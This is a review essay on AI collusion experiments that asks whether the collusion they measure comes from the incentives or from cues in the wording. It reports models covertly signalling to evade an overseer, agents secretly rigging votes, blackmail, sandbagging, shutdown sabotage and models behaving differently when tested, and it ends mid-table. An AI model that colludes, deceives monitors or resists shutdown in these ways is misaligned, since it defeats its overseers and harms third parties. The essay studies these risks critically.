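# Scenario framing and demand characteristics in AI collusion experiments

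## What a collusion experiment with language models consists of

Collusion experiments test whether AI programs that work together will cooperate in ways they hide from the people they work for. Researchers began running them on language models around 2023, and most take place in invented settings, such as a trading desk, a committee, a hospital or a card game. The researchers describe the setting in text, and the model being tested responds to that description.

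A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. When it responds, it can draw only on that training and the text it is currently given. Applications usually begin that text with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that come from whoever built the application and that the end user normally does not see. OpenAI (2024) classes these as developer messages, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out the company's intention that models follow applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. If a system prompt gives the model a job, a motive and a set of colleagues, the model will generally play that role.

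*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar et al., 2026) defines an agent as something autonomous that perceives an environment and acts to achieve goals. In these experiments, an agent is a language model with a goal and a short list of possible actions, such as sending a message, casting a vote or claiming a task. A multi-agent episode is one complete run with several agents. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), for example, three to eight copies of an open model, Qwen3-14B, form a committee. They discuss a case in four public rounds and then vote between two options, one of which the evidence supports. In some episodes, one or a few members also have private instructions to steer the group toward the other option without being noticed. If two or more members have these instructions, they share a private channel. A monitor scores each member's messages, and the researchers check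 the votes.

Collusion has no agreed definition, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They describe it as secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others, typically in breach of some law, rule or ethical standard. Nakamura and colleagues do not require secrecy. They define collusion as a group of agents coordinating to steer the system toward outcomes that conflict with the objective its designers set. A working definition that covers both is cooperation between some agents that is hidden from, or forbidden by, the people they answer to, and that harms others or defeats the operator's purpose. This definition does not require intent, which Hammond and colleagues think may be hard to ascribe to simpler AI systems. It also excludes ordinary teamwork, such as two agents dividing up tasks in a private chat when nobody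 is harmed and the operator would not object.

To collude, agents may need to communicate unobserved. If they have a private channel, they can message each other openly there. Without one, they can signal covertly by hiding information in messages that look ordinary to anyone else, which is called steganography.

### The insider-trading case study

Mohsin and Rahman credit the term "secret collusion" to Motwani and colleagues, whose *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) is one of the earliest works in the field. Most of the paper is about the skills that covert signalling would require, which the researchers compared across six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In one test, they instructed a sender to get a secret word past an overseer to a receiver. Pairs of GPT-4 agents succeeded in 26% of runs, and pairs of GPT-2 agents never did. This is evidence of what a model can do when asked. The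 paper's insider-trading case study addresses what a model tends to do when nobody asks.

The researchers told GPT-4, the most capable model they had, to act as an adviser in the finance industry working for the government. They instructed it to give only general information about trading, never insider information, and said that an overseer was monitoring all its conversations. The same prompt then listed four pieces of confidential news about large technology companies, including that Microsoft had lost a contract and that funds should start selling the stock. A user wrote that they planned to invest in Microsoft and asked whether they should.

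GPT-4 declined to advise the user and pointed them to public disclosures. The researchers then added some material to the prompt, along with a statement that only the model and the user could see it. When the user asked the same ordinary question again, GPT-4 answered with a covert signal to sell, although no one had told it to signal anything. The added material was hardly neutral, because the researchers had invented it for the experiment and it was about language models communicating.

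They went on to vary the prompt:

- When they stated outright that the overseer lacked the shared material, GPT-4 leaked.
- When they stated that the overseer had access to everything, it declined.
- When they kept the material but deleted the sentence about exclusive access, it declined.
- When they removed the overseer and kept the rule, it leaked.
- When they removed the rule as well, it passed on the news about the lost contract.
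- When they added that this was no game and that the model was deployed in the real world, it still leaked.

Motwani and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 clearly understood the three parties' roles and colluded only when it knew it would not be caught. The results fit that conclusion, but the evidence is limited. They call the study qualitative, and for each variation they print sample exchanges but give no rate over repeated runs. They also saw nothing similar in any other model. GPT-4's partner in the collusion was a single scripted question, so only GPT-4 had a decision to make. The overseer appears in the printed exchanges only as a sentence in the prompt. The assurance about the real world was also a sentence in the prompt, and GPT-4 could not check it.

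The most informative comparison is between the prompts with and without the sentence about exclusive access. GPT-4 leaked when the sentence was included and declined when it was removed. Taken literally, the sentence describes who can see what, and an agent that wanted to leak would have good reason to act on it. But it is also odd for an employer to mention what the overseer can't see right after a rule against leaking, and a reader who noticed this might guess the purpose of the exercise. Psychologists call such hints, taken together, demand characteristics. The case study cannot separate these two readings because the same sentence provides both the information about access and the hint about the exercise's purpose.

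### The parts of a scenario

Almost every later experiment has the same components as this one, in different proportions. A researcher can vary the situation itself, meaning the agents' available actions, information or payoffs. The researcher can also keep the situation fixed and vary only the framing, which is how the situation is described.

| Part | In the insider-trading study | A change to the situation | A change to the description only |
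|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Finance adviser working for the government | The agent gains a power, such as a vote | The same job gets a new title or a personality |
| Goal | Give users general information about trading | The agent has a different outcome to bring about | The same outcome, in more urgent words |
| Payoff | None stated | An outcome earns more points | The same points go by the name of "profit" or "survival" |
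| Channel | Ordinary replies, plus material supposedly hidden from the overseer | A private line opens | The private line gets the label "secret" |
| Rule | No insider information | The rule disappears, or a breach now costs something | The same rule, phrased as a law or as a house policy |
| Monitor | One sentence announcing an overseer | Someone reads the messages and can act on them | The same reader goes by "overseer" or "colleague" |
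| Scoring | The researchers read the replies | The score feeds back into the agents' rewards | The researchers call the same behaviour collusion or teamwork |

A rough test of whether a change alters the situation or only its framing is to imagine an agent that takes every statement literally and ignores connotation. If the change gives that agent a new reason to act, it alters the situation. The test is harder to apply when a word both states a fact and carries a connotation, as "secret" does if nothing else in the prompt establishes that outsiders cannot read the channel.

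A theory of collusion would start with incentives. Motwani's group treats an agent's overall objective *J* as the sum of *g*, how well it does at its main task, and *h*, how well it keeps to the conditions attached to that task. Suppose colluding raises *g* whether or not anyone finds out, and lowers *h* only if someone does. Secret collusion then yields a higher *J* than either honest work or open collusion. The group also ranks honest work above open collusion, which requires the penalty for getting caught to outweigh the gain. On this account, an agent can collude without any taste for deceit, as long as its objective rewards undetected collusion. But the insider-trading prompt given to GPT-4 included no reward for leaking and no penalty for discovery. If the model had an incentive, it came from outside the scenario, and the researchers suspect it came from the model's training to provide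 useful information.

An experiment's rules help determine what counts as an offence. When Motwani and colleagues removed the ban on insider information from the prompt, GPT-4's answer no longer broke any rule it had been given. Calling that answer collusion would rely on a norm the model had to supply itself.

An experiment can come fairly close to changing only the agents' situation by adding a communication channel. Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, presented it in the same way as the public one, and neither told the agents to collude nor hinted that they should. The channel let the pair talk unobserved, but it also let them talk more, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate these effects. An experiment can also keep a tool the same and change only how it is described. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing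 LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) found that only two of twelve models refused a secret tool described as unfair, and both accepted the same tool when the wording was neutral.

Monitors range from working systems to mere announcements. Mohsin and Rahman run a classifier on the internal activity of the model behind each committee member, but it has no effect on the discussion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) told agents that their behaviour or their thoughts would be monitored, so the agents encountered the monitor only as a line of text. An agent can respond only to monitoring it knows about or suspects, so a merely announced monitor may influence it more than a working one nobody has mentioned.

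Agents usually don't see how they are scored, so the scoring can't affect their behaviour, but it can determine whether an experiment finds collusion. Mohsin and Rahman count a collusion attempt as successful when every colluder votes for the target option, which happened in 412 of 1,000 attempts. The other 588 count as failures, though some of those agents may have tried hard to collude. Nakamura and colleagues score each episode both on the agents' actions and on their messages, which another language model rates for signs of collusion. Across nineteen models, the plain private channel raised the message ratings but produced no detectable gain for the pair in their actions, so whether those agents colluded depends on which score is used.

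Finding out which part of a scenario made its agents collude takes at least two versions that differ as little as possible. Mohsin and Rahman ran a few such versions of their committee scenario. When agents had the collusive brief, and a private channel if two or more of them held it, all the briefed agents voted for the target in 41% of 1,000 episodes. They did so in 2% of 600 episodes when they had the same channel but a brief with an honest motive, and in 43% of 300 when they had the collusive brief, no channel and an instruction to act alone. On that committee, the brief seems to explain nearly all of the voting for the target, and the channel very little. But a brief combines a motive, a target and a request to go unnoticed, and an agent that follows one may only be doing what it thinks whoever wrote it wants.

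## Demand characteristics in people and in language models

People who take part in psychology experiments try to work out what the researcher wants. Martin Orne's *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962) uses the term demand characteristics for the "totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". These cues include campus rumours, how the study recruits people, the laboratory, and everything the experimenter says or implies. The procedure can also be a cue. Someone who takes the same test twice, with a treatment in between, will guess that the treatment is meant to change the score.

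### The good subject

In his simplest demonstration, Orne asked some acquaintances for a favour and, when they agreed, told them to do five push-ups. They tended to ask "Why?" When he gave the same instruction to others who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment, they typically asked "Where?"

In a pilot study, subjects received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and were told to keep working until the experimenter returned. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. In another version, subjects had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next. They still tended to carry on for hours, and afterwards they explained the task as an endurance test or something similar. Orne called this work highly informal, with three or four people in each group.

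Orne thought that most subjects want the study to succeed, and noted how often they ask afterwards, "Did I ruin the experiment?" What he called a "good subject" behaves in a way that confirms the hypothesis. He compared this to playing a role without being fully aware of it, and did not think it was mainly deliberate.

A later experiment on sensory deprivation was more controlled. Two groups spent four hours alone in a quiet, well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, so neither group was deprived of sights or sounds. For one group, the session was made to look like a deprivation study, with release forms and a red panic button. The ten people in the other group had no button and were told they were control subjects. Thirteen of 14 measures differed between the groups in the direction Orne predicted, six of them significantly at the lenient 10% level. A combined test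 gave a one-tailed probability of 0.001. These cues had produced some of the effects that researchers usually attributed to deprivation.

Orne added that only the cues a subject perceives can have an effect, so the same procedure may have clear demand characteristics for psychology students and none for soldiers. He also suspected that the most powerful cues convey the experiment's purpose without being obvious. When the purpose is blatant, people may respond against the expected result to try to be honest.

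Orne thought no experiment could be free of such cues, so he proposed ways to measure them. He later called these methods quasi-controls, a term used in the title of a 1969 chapter listed on the University of Pennsylvania's *Martin Theodore Orne* page. The simplest is to ask subjects afterwards what they thought the study was about, and to keep pressing when they say they don't know. But subjects and experimenters both have reasons to prefer a naive answer, because experimenters may have to discard the data of a subject who guessed correctly.

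In a pre-experimental inquiry, people from the same population as the real subjects see the materials and hear the procedure but never do the task. They then say what they think the experiment is trying to prove and how they would have responded. Orne also used simulating subjects. In his hypnosis research, these were people who could not enter hypnosis but pretended to. The experimenter did not know who was pretending, and the simulators fooled even well-trained hypnotists. If simulators behave just like real subjects, the cues alone could explain the behaviour. Orne cautioned that this does not prove they do, because the real subjects may not have used all the cues available to them.

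### What carries over to a model

People may volunteer for experiments in the hope of contributing to science, whereas language models have been trained to produce responses that people or automatic graders rate highly. Their training text also includes descriptions of many experiments.

The essay *Demand characteristics* argues that this is enough to produce the same problem, even if the model has no wish to please. A model learns from its training text how AI companies evaluate models. Working out what a grader is looking for raises its score, so reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns high scores, makes this reasoning more common. The essay's main evidence comes from an experimental model studied by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. The share of runs in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0% early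 in training to 20.6% late in training, although the training in between targeted only its capabilities. This rise fits the essay's account, but a model with hidden goals would also benefit from spotting tests. The essay concedes that the two explanations are hardest to tell apart when the model searches for the grading script.

Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, propose an explanation closer to Orne's good subject. They suggest that some models misbehave in safety tests out of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear, because safety researchers find misbehaviour interesting. They passed existing transcripts of suspicious behaviour through an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, and examined its internal activity. Activity associated with ratings was 75% higher when the transcript came from a monitored conversation,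 while activity associated with getting caught was only 7% higher. But the model was processing existing transcripts, so this may reflect their subject matter as much as any motive. Baek and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot distinguish sycophancy from scheming in these tests.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) is the most direct test of whether naming a hypothesis changes a model's behaviour. It uses Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. Human subjects go along with the group about 37% of the time. When the prompt presented the experiment as a routine task, the open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed in 120 trials. When the prompt said it was a replication of Asch's experiment, the model conformed in 83.3% of trials. In its conforming responses, it stated the correct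 answer before giving the group's wrong one. Two Llama models conformed in less than 1% of trials, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

Bose notes that the words "Asch conformity" might work as an instruction to conform. Giving the model the name of a different experiment would help show whether it was following the label or recognising the task, but Bose has not yet run that test. Either way, the result differs from what Orne suspected about people, because the most blatant cue possible had a very large effect. The effect also varied between models, so a collusion prompt that has no demand characteristics for one model may have strong ones for another.

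In economics, *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) lists minimising experimenter demand effects among the principles that such research should follow. Orne's quasi-controls are easy to run on models, because a researcher can show the full prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and ask what result the experimenter expects. The copy comes from the same population as the experimental subjects and retains nothing from the earlier run.

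The answer is harder to interpret, because a model that can name the hypothesis when asked may not have used it during the task. Similarly, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) warns against confusing a model's ability to classify a transcript as a test with knowledge that it is being tested itself. Comparing the model with another copy told to act like a colluder is also hard to interpret. A person under hypnosis and a person faking it are presumably in different states, but a model in a collusion scenario is already playing a part that someone wrote, so if the copy behaves the same way, both may be doing the same thing.

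### Four routes from wording to behaviour

A cue can change what a model does in at least four ways.

The model may be obeying an implied instruction, since developers train models to follow instructions that a prompt only implies. In the insider-trading case study, GPT-4 could have taken the sentence about exclusive access as permission to leak. If so, telling the model plainly that the operator does not want the leak should stop it from leaking, even if detection remains impossible.

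A model may also treat the scenario as a story about traders or conspirators and continue it the way such stories usually go. If so, changing the characters and setting should affect its behavior more than changing the incentives.

A third possibility is that the model infers payoffs from the words. "Secret" suggests that nobody will find out, "overseer" suggests that someone can impose a penalty, and "rival" suggests that another agent's loss is one's own gain. An agent that responds to these suggestions is using information, and the experimenter may have changed the situation without meaning to. To test for this, researchers can state the payoffs and the chance of detection explicitly, then see whether the loaded word still changes the model's behavior.

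Finally, a model may behave better or worse when it suspects a test. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, report that some reasoning models that detect a test try to pass it, or comply more readily with harmful requests if nothing real seems to be at stake. According to *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, the effect depends on what the model thinks the environment is for.

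The behaviour could also have causes other than these routes. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four explanations for behaviour that looks like misalignment: following ambiguous instructions, role-play, habits shaped by reward such as "finish the task", and a genuine internal goal. The last two require no hint from the experimenter. For example, two agents might conceal something from a monitor simply because the job goes faster that way. So an experiment that ruled out the four routes above would still not show that the agents had a hidden goal of their own.

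### Framing, priming and the Hawthorne effect

Several other effects of wording and setting resemble demand characteristics, and they require different controls.

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same options are described in different words. They don't have to guess the purpose of the study. The tool experiment by Zeng and Rudzicz is a possible example from collusion research, since the two models that refused a secret tool described as unfair accepted it under neutral wording. This change would be a demand effect if the models had taken the word "unfair" as a sign that the researchers were testing their ethics.

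The two can be hard to tell apart, as one of Bose's other tests shows. People tend to prefer a sure outcome to a gamble when the options are described as gains, and the gamble when they are described as losses. With a routine prompt, the rate at which gpt-oss-120B chose the sure option differed by only 2 percentage points between the two descriptions. When the prompt named the study, the difference grew to 62 points. A researcher who had used only the second prompt would have reported a strong framing effect.

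Priming means that exposure to an idea makes related responses more likely, whether or not the subject sees a connection. In the insider-trading study, the material about language models communicating might have primed GPT-4 to signal covertly. But that material was not enough on its own, at least in the printed exchanges, where GPT-4 declined without the sentence about exclusive access.

The Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour caused by the belief that someone is watching. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) proposes a "synthetic" version for language models, without assuming that they are aware of anything. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* told agents that someone would monitor their behaviour, which could produce this effect. Agents might collude less because they expect an observer, without knowing that the study is about collusion.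 If they instead took the announcement as a hint that they were supposed to evade the monitor, and colluded more, that would be a demand effect.

### The artefact argument

Orne's concern leads to an argument that the collusion in these experiments is an artefact, meaning a product of the method. The argument has four premises:

1. The scenarios contain cues that point to collusion.
2. The models read those cues.
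3. The cues cause the collusive behaviour.
4. Real systems lack those cues.

If all four premises are true, the measured rates of collusion do not transfer to real systems. Each premise could be false, and refuting each one would require different evidence.

A pre-experimental inquiry could refute the first premise for a particular scenario. Researchers would show the prompt to fresh copies of the model, and perhaps to people, and ask what the experiment was about. If the respondents mentioned collusion no more often than they did for an ordinary teamwork task, the cues would be weak or absent. The plain private channel used by Nakamura and colleagues might pass this test, because the prompt didn't hint at how to use it. But it still gave two agents a channel that the others lacked, and as Orne noted, a procedure can itself be a cue.

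The second premise would fail if models could not identify the purpose of the scenario. If the models that do identify it collude no more than the rest, that would count against the third premise but not the second. Orne found the opposite pattern in people in his first study using the concept, where the effect appeared only in subjects who could state the hypothesis. Baek and colleagues found that text written in the style of an AI researcher made models 13 to 27 percentage points more likely to say they were under evaluation. That shows some sensitivity to cues about testing, but recognising a test is easier than guessing what it is meant to find.

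The argument depends most on the third premise. It would be refuted if agents colluded just as often after the cues were removed. It would also be weakened if the cues stayed in place and collusion disappeared once agents had nothing to gain from it. Bose's conformity results show that a cue can have a very large effect in one model and none in another. The experiment's name did not affect Llama 3.3 70B until the prompt also described it as warm and cooperative, and then it conformed in 46.2% of trials. That rate fell to 3.8% when the task used invented symbols instead of lines.

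The committee experiment by Mohsin and Rahman seems to support the third premise only if an instruction counts as a cue. The collusive brief accounted for nearly all of the voting for the target, but it was an instruction, which is much more than a hint. If "cue" covers anything in a prompt that makes collusion more likely, the third premise becomes almost trivially true, and the fourth becomes much harder to defend.

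No prompt experiment can settle the fourth premise, because it is about how people build and use real systems. A firm might well tell a pricing agent to maximise profit, mention that another program checks its messages, and give it a private channel to a second agent. If real systems contain the same wording as the experiments, the response to that wording is part of the risk. Real incidents would also be relevant, because if agents colluded in a real system with no such cues, the third premise could not be true in general. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that existing experiments are often unrealistic and may show capability rather than propensity, so it looks for incidents outside the laboratory.

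Cues in an experiment can suppress behaviour as well as encourage it, so demand characteristics do not by themselves imply that real agents collude less than experimental ones. Stanford HAI's *Large language models just want to be liked*, an interview with researchers who gave models personality questionnaires, reports that the models recognised the questionnaire after a handful of questions and shifted their answers towards what society values. A model that recognises a collusion test might likewise collude less than it would in real use.

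Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, are similarly cautious about the wider field. They reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and found that none had high external validity, meaning good grounds for expecting the findings to hold outside the experiment. They rate strategic deception as "weakly plausible", which is a judgement about the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. They also stress that weak evidence of a danger is not evidence of safety. The artefact argument therefore gives reason to doubt the measured rates, but it doesn't provide a lower estimate to replace them. It mostly doesn't affect findings about capability, because researchers testing what agents can do may tell them to do it.

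### "Lessons from a Chimp" and the replies to it

The best-known critique along these lines is *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The paper compares research on AI scheming, which it defines as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Those attempts lost credibility when Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, went through recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. The paper also recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof but was responding to its trainer's breathing. Hans did not know what anyone was trying to prove, so a subject can respond to an experimenter's cues without guessing the hypothesis.

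The first of the paper's four criticisms is that the evidence is often anecdotal. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 deceives a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, into solving a test designed to keep bots out. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

The second charge is that many studies lack hypotheses and control conditions. In a study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge, and the models did. Summerfield and colleagues object that the models may just have been following instructions. A study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible hacks, although a model might make such a move simply by playing badly.

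Summerfield and colleagues' third criticism is weak theory. They argue that studies rarely specify what would count as scheming, and so rely on elaborate stories that invite bad behaviour. In one Anthropic study, a model blackmails an employee after learning of an affair. They note that the scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways of meeting its goal. They suggest trying the same structure with a harmless cover story. For example, a researcher could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also inform it that another is better. If the model wavered between them, it would not seem like a threat to humanity, even though the conflict has the same form as in many scheming studies.

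Finally, they criticize researchers for describing the results in language that assumes beliefs and intentions. They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone, and whose performance does not predict behavior off stage.

Their examples involve single models, and their criticisms apply to some collusion studies more than others. The complaint about anecdotes applies to the insider-trading case study, but much less to the committee experiment. The dessert test would be useful for both. If agents with a private channel agree to break a trivial rule as often as they agree to rig a market, their high rate of collusion is weak evidence of any attraction to serious wrongdoing.

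Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the objection that the capability to scheme is dangerous whatever the propensity. They reply that the danger is very different when a model is fully compliant, because people can tell it what to do. This is less reassuring for collusion, because the person giving the instructions may want the model to collude, for example to fix prices. The paper also rejects the argument that high stakes justify accepting weaker evidence, on the grounds that judging evidence by the importance of its conclusion encourages groupthink. It concedes that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, because AI capabilities are growing quickly and a study that waits for every possible control may come out too late to be useful.

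One researcher who worked on several of the criticised experiments largely accepted the points about anecdotes and controls. However, the researcher argued that controls are essential for claims about propensity but matter less in red-teaming, where the aim is to find any case in which a model breaks its rules, and that the blackmail study had been presented as a stress test from the start. The researcher also used the actor comparison in reply, arguing that if a model plays characters, it makes sense to describe what a character wants, and that the default assistant is the most important character because users usually meet that one. That seems right to me for ordinary use, but most collusion experiments assign the model some other role, and the default assistant might not behave the same way.

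Gupta and colleagues discuss a study in which models sabotaged their own shutdown, apparently to preserve themselves. A later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. Gupta and colleagues argue that a study needs more evidence to claim why a model did something than to claim that it did it.

The most substantial response is an experiment from the same institute as the original critique. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, pre-registered their study and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 environments. They measured unsanctioned behaviour, such as an assistant suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing it, while independently varying 12 features of each environment. Six were strategic, meaning that they affected whether misbehaviour would serve a goal, such as a conflict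 with humans or the chance of human review. The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned actions, irrelevant filler and the date. The model they fitted was

odds of unsanctioned behaviour = exp(*b* + *c*₁(*F*₁) + … + *c*₁₂(*F*₁₂)),

where *b* is a baseline, each *F* is one feature and each *c* is its estimated effect. Doubling the odds takes a rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 33% to about 50%.

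Strategic and non-strategic features had roughly equal predictive power, and the strategic share neither grew nor shrank as models became more capable. Stated goals, goal conflicts and explicit discouragement of actions that humans would not approve of had some of the largest effects. If these results extend to collusion, neither incentives nor wording would fully explain it. However, the strategic and non-strategic categories do not correspond exactly to incentives and wording. For example, a stated goal counts as strategic here, but it is also an instruction that a compliant model would follow.

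The study also addresses a problem with revising scenarios to elicit misbehaviour, which Järviniemi and colleagues had to do because the first versions of their environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour. Suppose a researcher keeps revising a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the researcher stopped revising at an unusually high result. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis, and they reduced it by testing each revision on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models. A collusion researcher who adjusts a private channel or a brief until the agents start to collude faces the same problem. None of the study's own environments has a group of agents plotting together, but in the closest one a model reviews transcripts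 from copies of itself, and the unsanctioned act is to recommend deployment although the copies cheated on their tasks.

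## The familiar-story explanation

A scenario's wording could produce collusion by resembling a familiar story. Novels, films and news reports often feature spies who smuggle out secrets and companies that fix prices, and some feature AIs with a language humans can't read. The hypothesis is that when a prompt resembles one of these stories, the model does what such characters usually do, and payoffs affect its choice only as much as they would affect the plot. This explanation doesn't require the model to have goals of its own or to infer what the experimenter hopes to find.

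### From next-word prediction to role-play

The usual reference for this idea is *Role-Play with Large Language Models* by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), which builds on a 2022 essay called *Simulators*. In the paper's account, a language model given the words *w*₁ … *w*ₙ assigns a probability P(*w*ₙ₊₁ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ) to every possible next word. A program draws one word from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the text begins by describing a character, the most likely continuations are things that someone of that description would say. The training text contains many characters and plots for the model to draw on, and the paper's examples include the rejected lover and the AI that attacks humans to protect itself.

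Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser, because it doesn't settle on a part in advance. Suppose a user plays twenty questions with a model and asks it to reveal the object it had in mind. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. In the same way, a prompt leaves several characters open. The chance of an action *a* is then roughly

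P(*a* | prompt) = Σ P(*c* | prompt) × P(*a* | *c*, prompt),

where the sum runs over the characters *c* that fit the prompt so far. A strategic reasoner would choose the action with the highest expected payoff. No payoff appears in this formula, so changing one matters only if it changes which characters fit or what they would do. Adding the word "cartel", on the other hand, shifts weight towards characters who fix prices.

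Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants, and were unsure how well their picture would hold after that training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) suggests that much of it does. In one experiment, the researchers trained an assistant model, Kimi-K2.6, on 8,000 short stories about people. Half featured helpful characters with an odd habit, such as talking about bees when told not to do something, and half featured dismissive characters with a different habit, such as talking about crows. In ordinary conversations afterwards, the model showed the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10%. When a system prompt told it to be dismissive, the pattern reversed. If this extends to collusion, a prompt that casts a model as a ruthless trader could bring out habits it rarely shows as an assistant.

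### Separating a story from a strategy

The two explanations often predict the same behaviour, because fictional conspirators respond to incentives too. In the insider-trading case study, GPT-4's leaks depended on what the overseer could see, which would be true of both a calculating agent and a spy in a film. An experiment can only separate the explanations if the behaviour typical of the genre differs from the behaviour the payoffs reward.

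| Change to the scenario | If the model is continuing a story | If the model is reasoning strategically |
|---|---|---|
| A different genre with the same payoffs | Collusion rises or falls with the genre | No change |
| Colluding no longer pays | Collusion continues | Collusion stops |
| The same payoffs in an unrecognisable plot | Collusion weakens | No change, if the model still understands the rules |

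The test of genre requires the payoffs to be the same in each story. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) calls two descriptions payoff-equivalent if they differ only in what the actions are called, so that every combination of actions earns each player the same payoff in both. Even then, a story can change what a player expects of the others. A strategic agent might cooperate more with a friend than with a competitor because it expects a friend to cooperate back.

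The experiments that bear most directly on these predictions measured how models investigate a problem, whether they cooperate openly, or how they respond to classic psychology experiments, but not whether they collude. The evidence from collusion studies is only suggestive. For example, when Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a plain private channel, their messages looked more collusive but the pair made no detectable gain. Agents acting out a conspiracy might behave like this, but so might strategic agents that weren't very good at colluding.

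### The same game in different stories

Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three text games with the same structure. The model investigates a disease outbreak on an island in the first, traces a computer fault at a company in the second, and solves a diamond theft in a mansion in the third. Each game has four stages, six locations and four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving around. The researchers ran 1,890 sessions with three models and ten personality descriptions.

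The models talked most in the medical game, read most in the computer game and ran the most tests in the detective game. For these three actions, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation as the personality did. The number of characters and documents varied a little between games, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

These habits often didn't help. Reading more in the computer game correlated with success, but for two of the three models, talking more in the medical game correlated with failure, and the same was true of running more tests in the detective game. This is the closest available evidence for the prediction that story-driven behaviour continues when it brings no gain. It is only a correlation, though, and an agent may talk more because it is already stuck.

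Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues reanalysed an older experiment by Lorè and Heydari that used games with explicit payoffs, estimating cooperation rates from its published charts. One of the games was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. GPT-4 cooperated in none of 300 runs when the story was a business meeting, and in about 296 when it was a conversation between friends. Trusting a friend can't explain this difference under the stated payoffs, because a player does better by defecting even against someone certain to cooperate.

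GPT-4 responded to payoffs in the business story, where its cooperation ranged from 0% to 100% across four games. In the story about friends, it cooperated at least 98.7% of the time in all four. So the story seems to have determined how much the payoffs mattered, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the friends in the prompt were aiming for a compromise, which is close to an instruction to cooperate, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

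*GT-HarmBench* (2026) added explicit payoffs to realistic scenarios. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, a game in which mutual aggression is the worst outcome, this raised self-interested equilibrium choices by 7.7 percentage points and lowered choices that were best for the group by 10.6, averaged over 14 models. When the prompt contained only the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, models made the self-interested choice about 91% of the time. That could reflect strategic reasoning, or it could reflect the resemblance between a bare table of payoffs and a textbook exercise, where the expected answer is to defect.

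*The Power of Stories* (Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest in form to collusion, because its agents play in groups. In the basic version, four copies of Llama 3.1 70B play five rounds. In each round, every agent receives ten tokens and decides how many to put in a shared pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the four. Each token contributed returns only 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375 tokens to the giver, so within a round an agent earns most by keeping everything.

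The researchers told each agent that a bedtime story from its mother influenced its behaviour. Groups whose members all had the same teamwork story generally contributed more than groups with a nonsense story or an instruction to maximise their own reward. When each agent had a randomly chosen story, those told to maximise their own reward earned the most. The agents cooperated openly and harmed nobody, so this wasn't collusion. The teamwork stories also contain many words about teamwork, and telling an agent that a story influences it is a strong hint to act accordingly.

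### The recognition study

The prediction about unrecognisable plots is the hardest to test, because a researcher has to disguise the story without changing the problem. Bose tried this with five classic psychology experiments. In each, the prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, which Bose calls the blind condition. The content was either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure. The model was given no persona, an agreeable one or a disagreeable one. The conformity experiment used three models, and the other four experiments used only gpt-oss-120B.

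The most informative result comes from the choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. The framing effect is the share choosing the sure outcome under the gain description, minus the share choosing it under the loss description. In people it is about 0.50. These are the results for gpt-oss-120B without a persona:

| Content | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook disease outbreak | 0.020 | 0.619 |
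| Invented non-medical scenarios | 0.019 | 0.787 |

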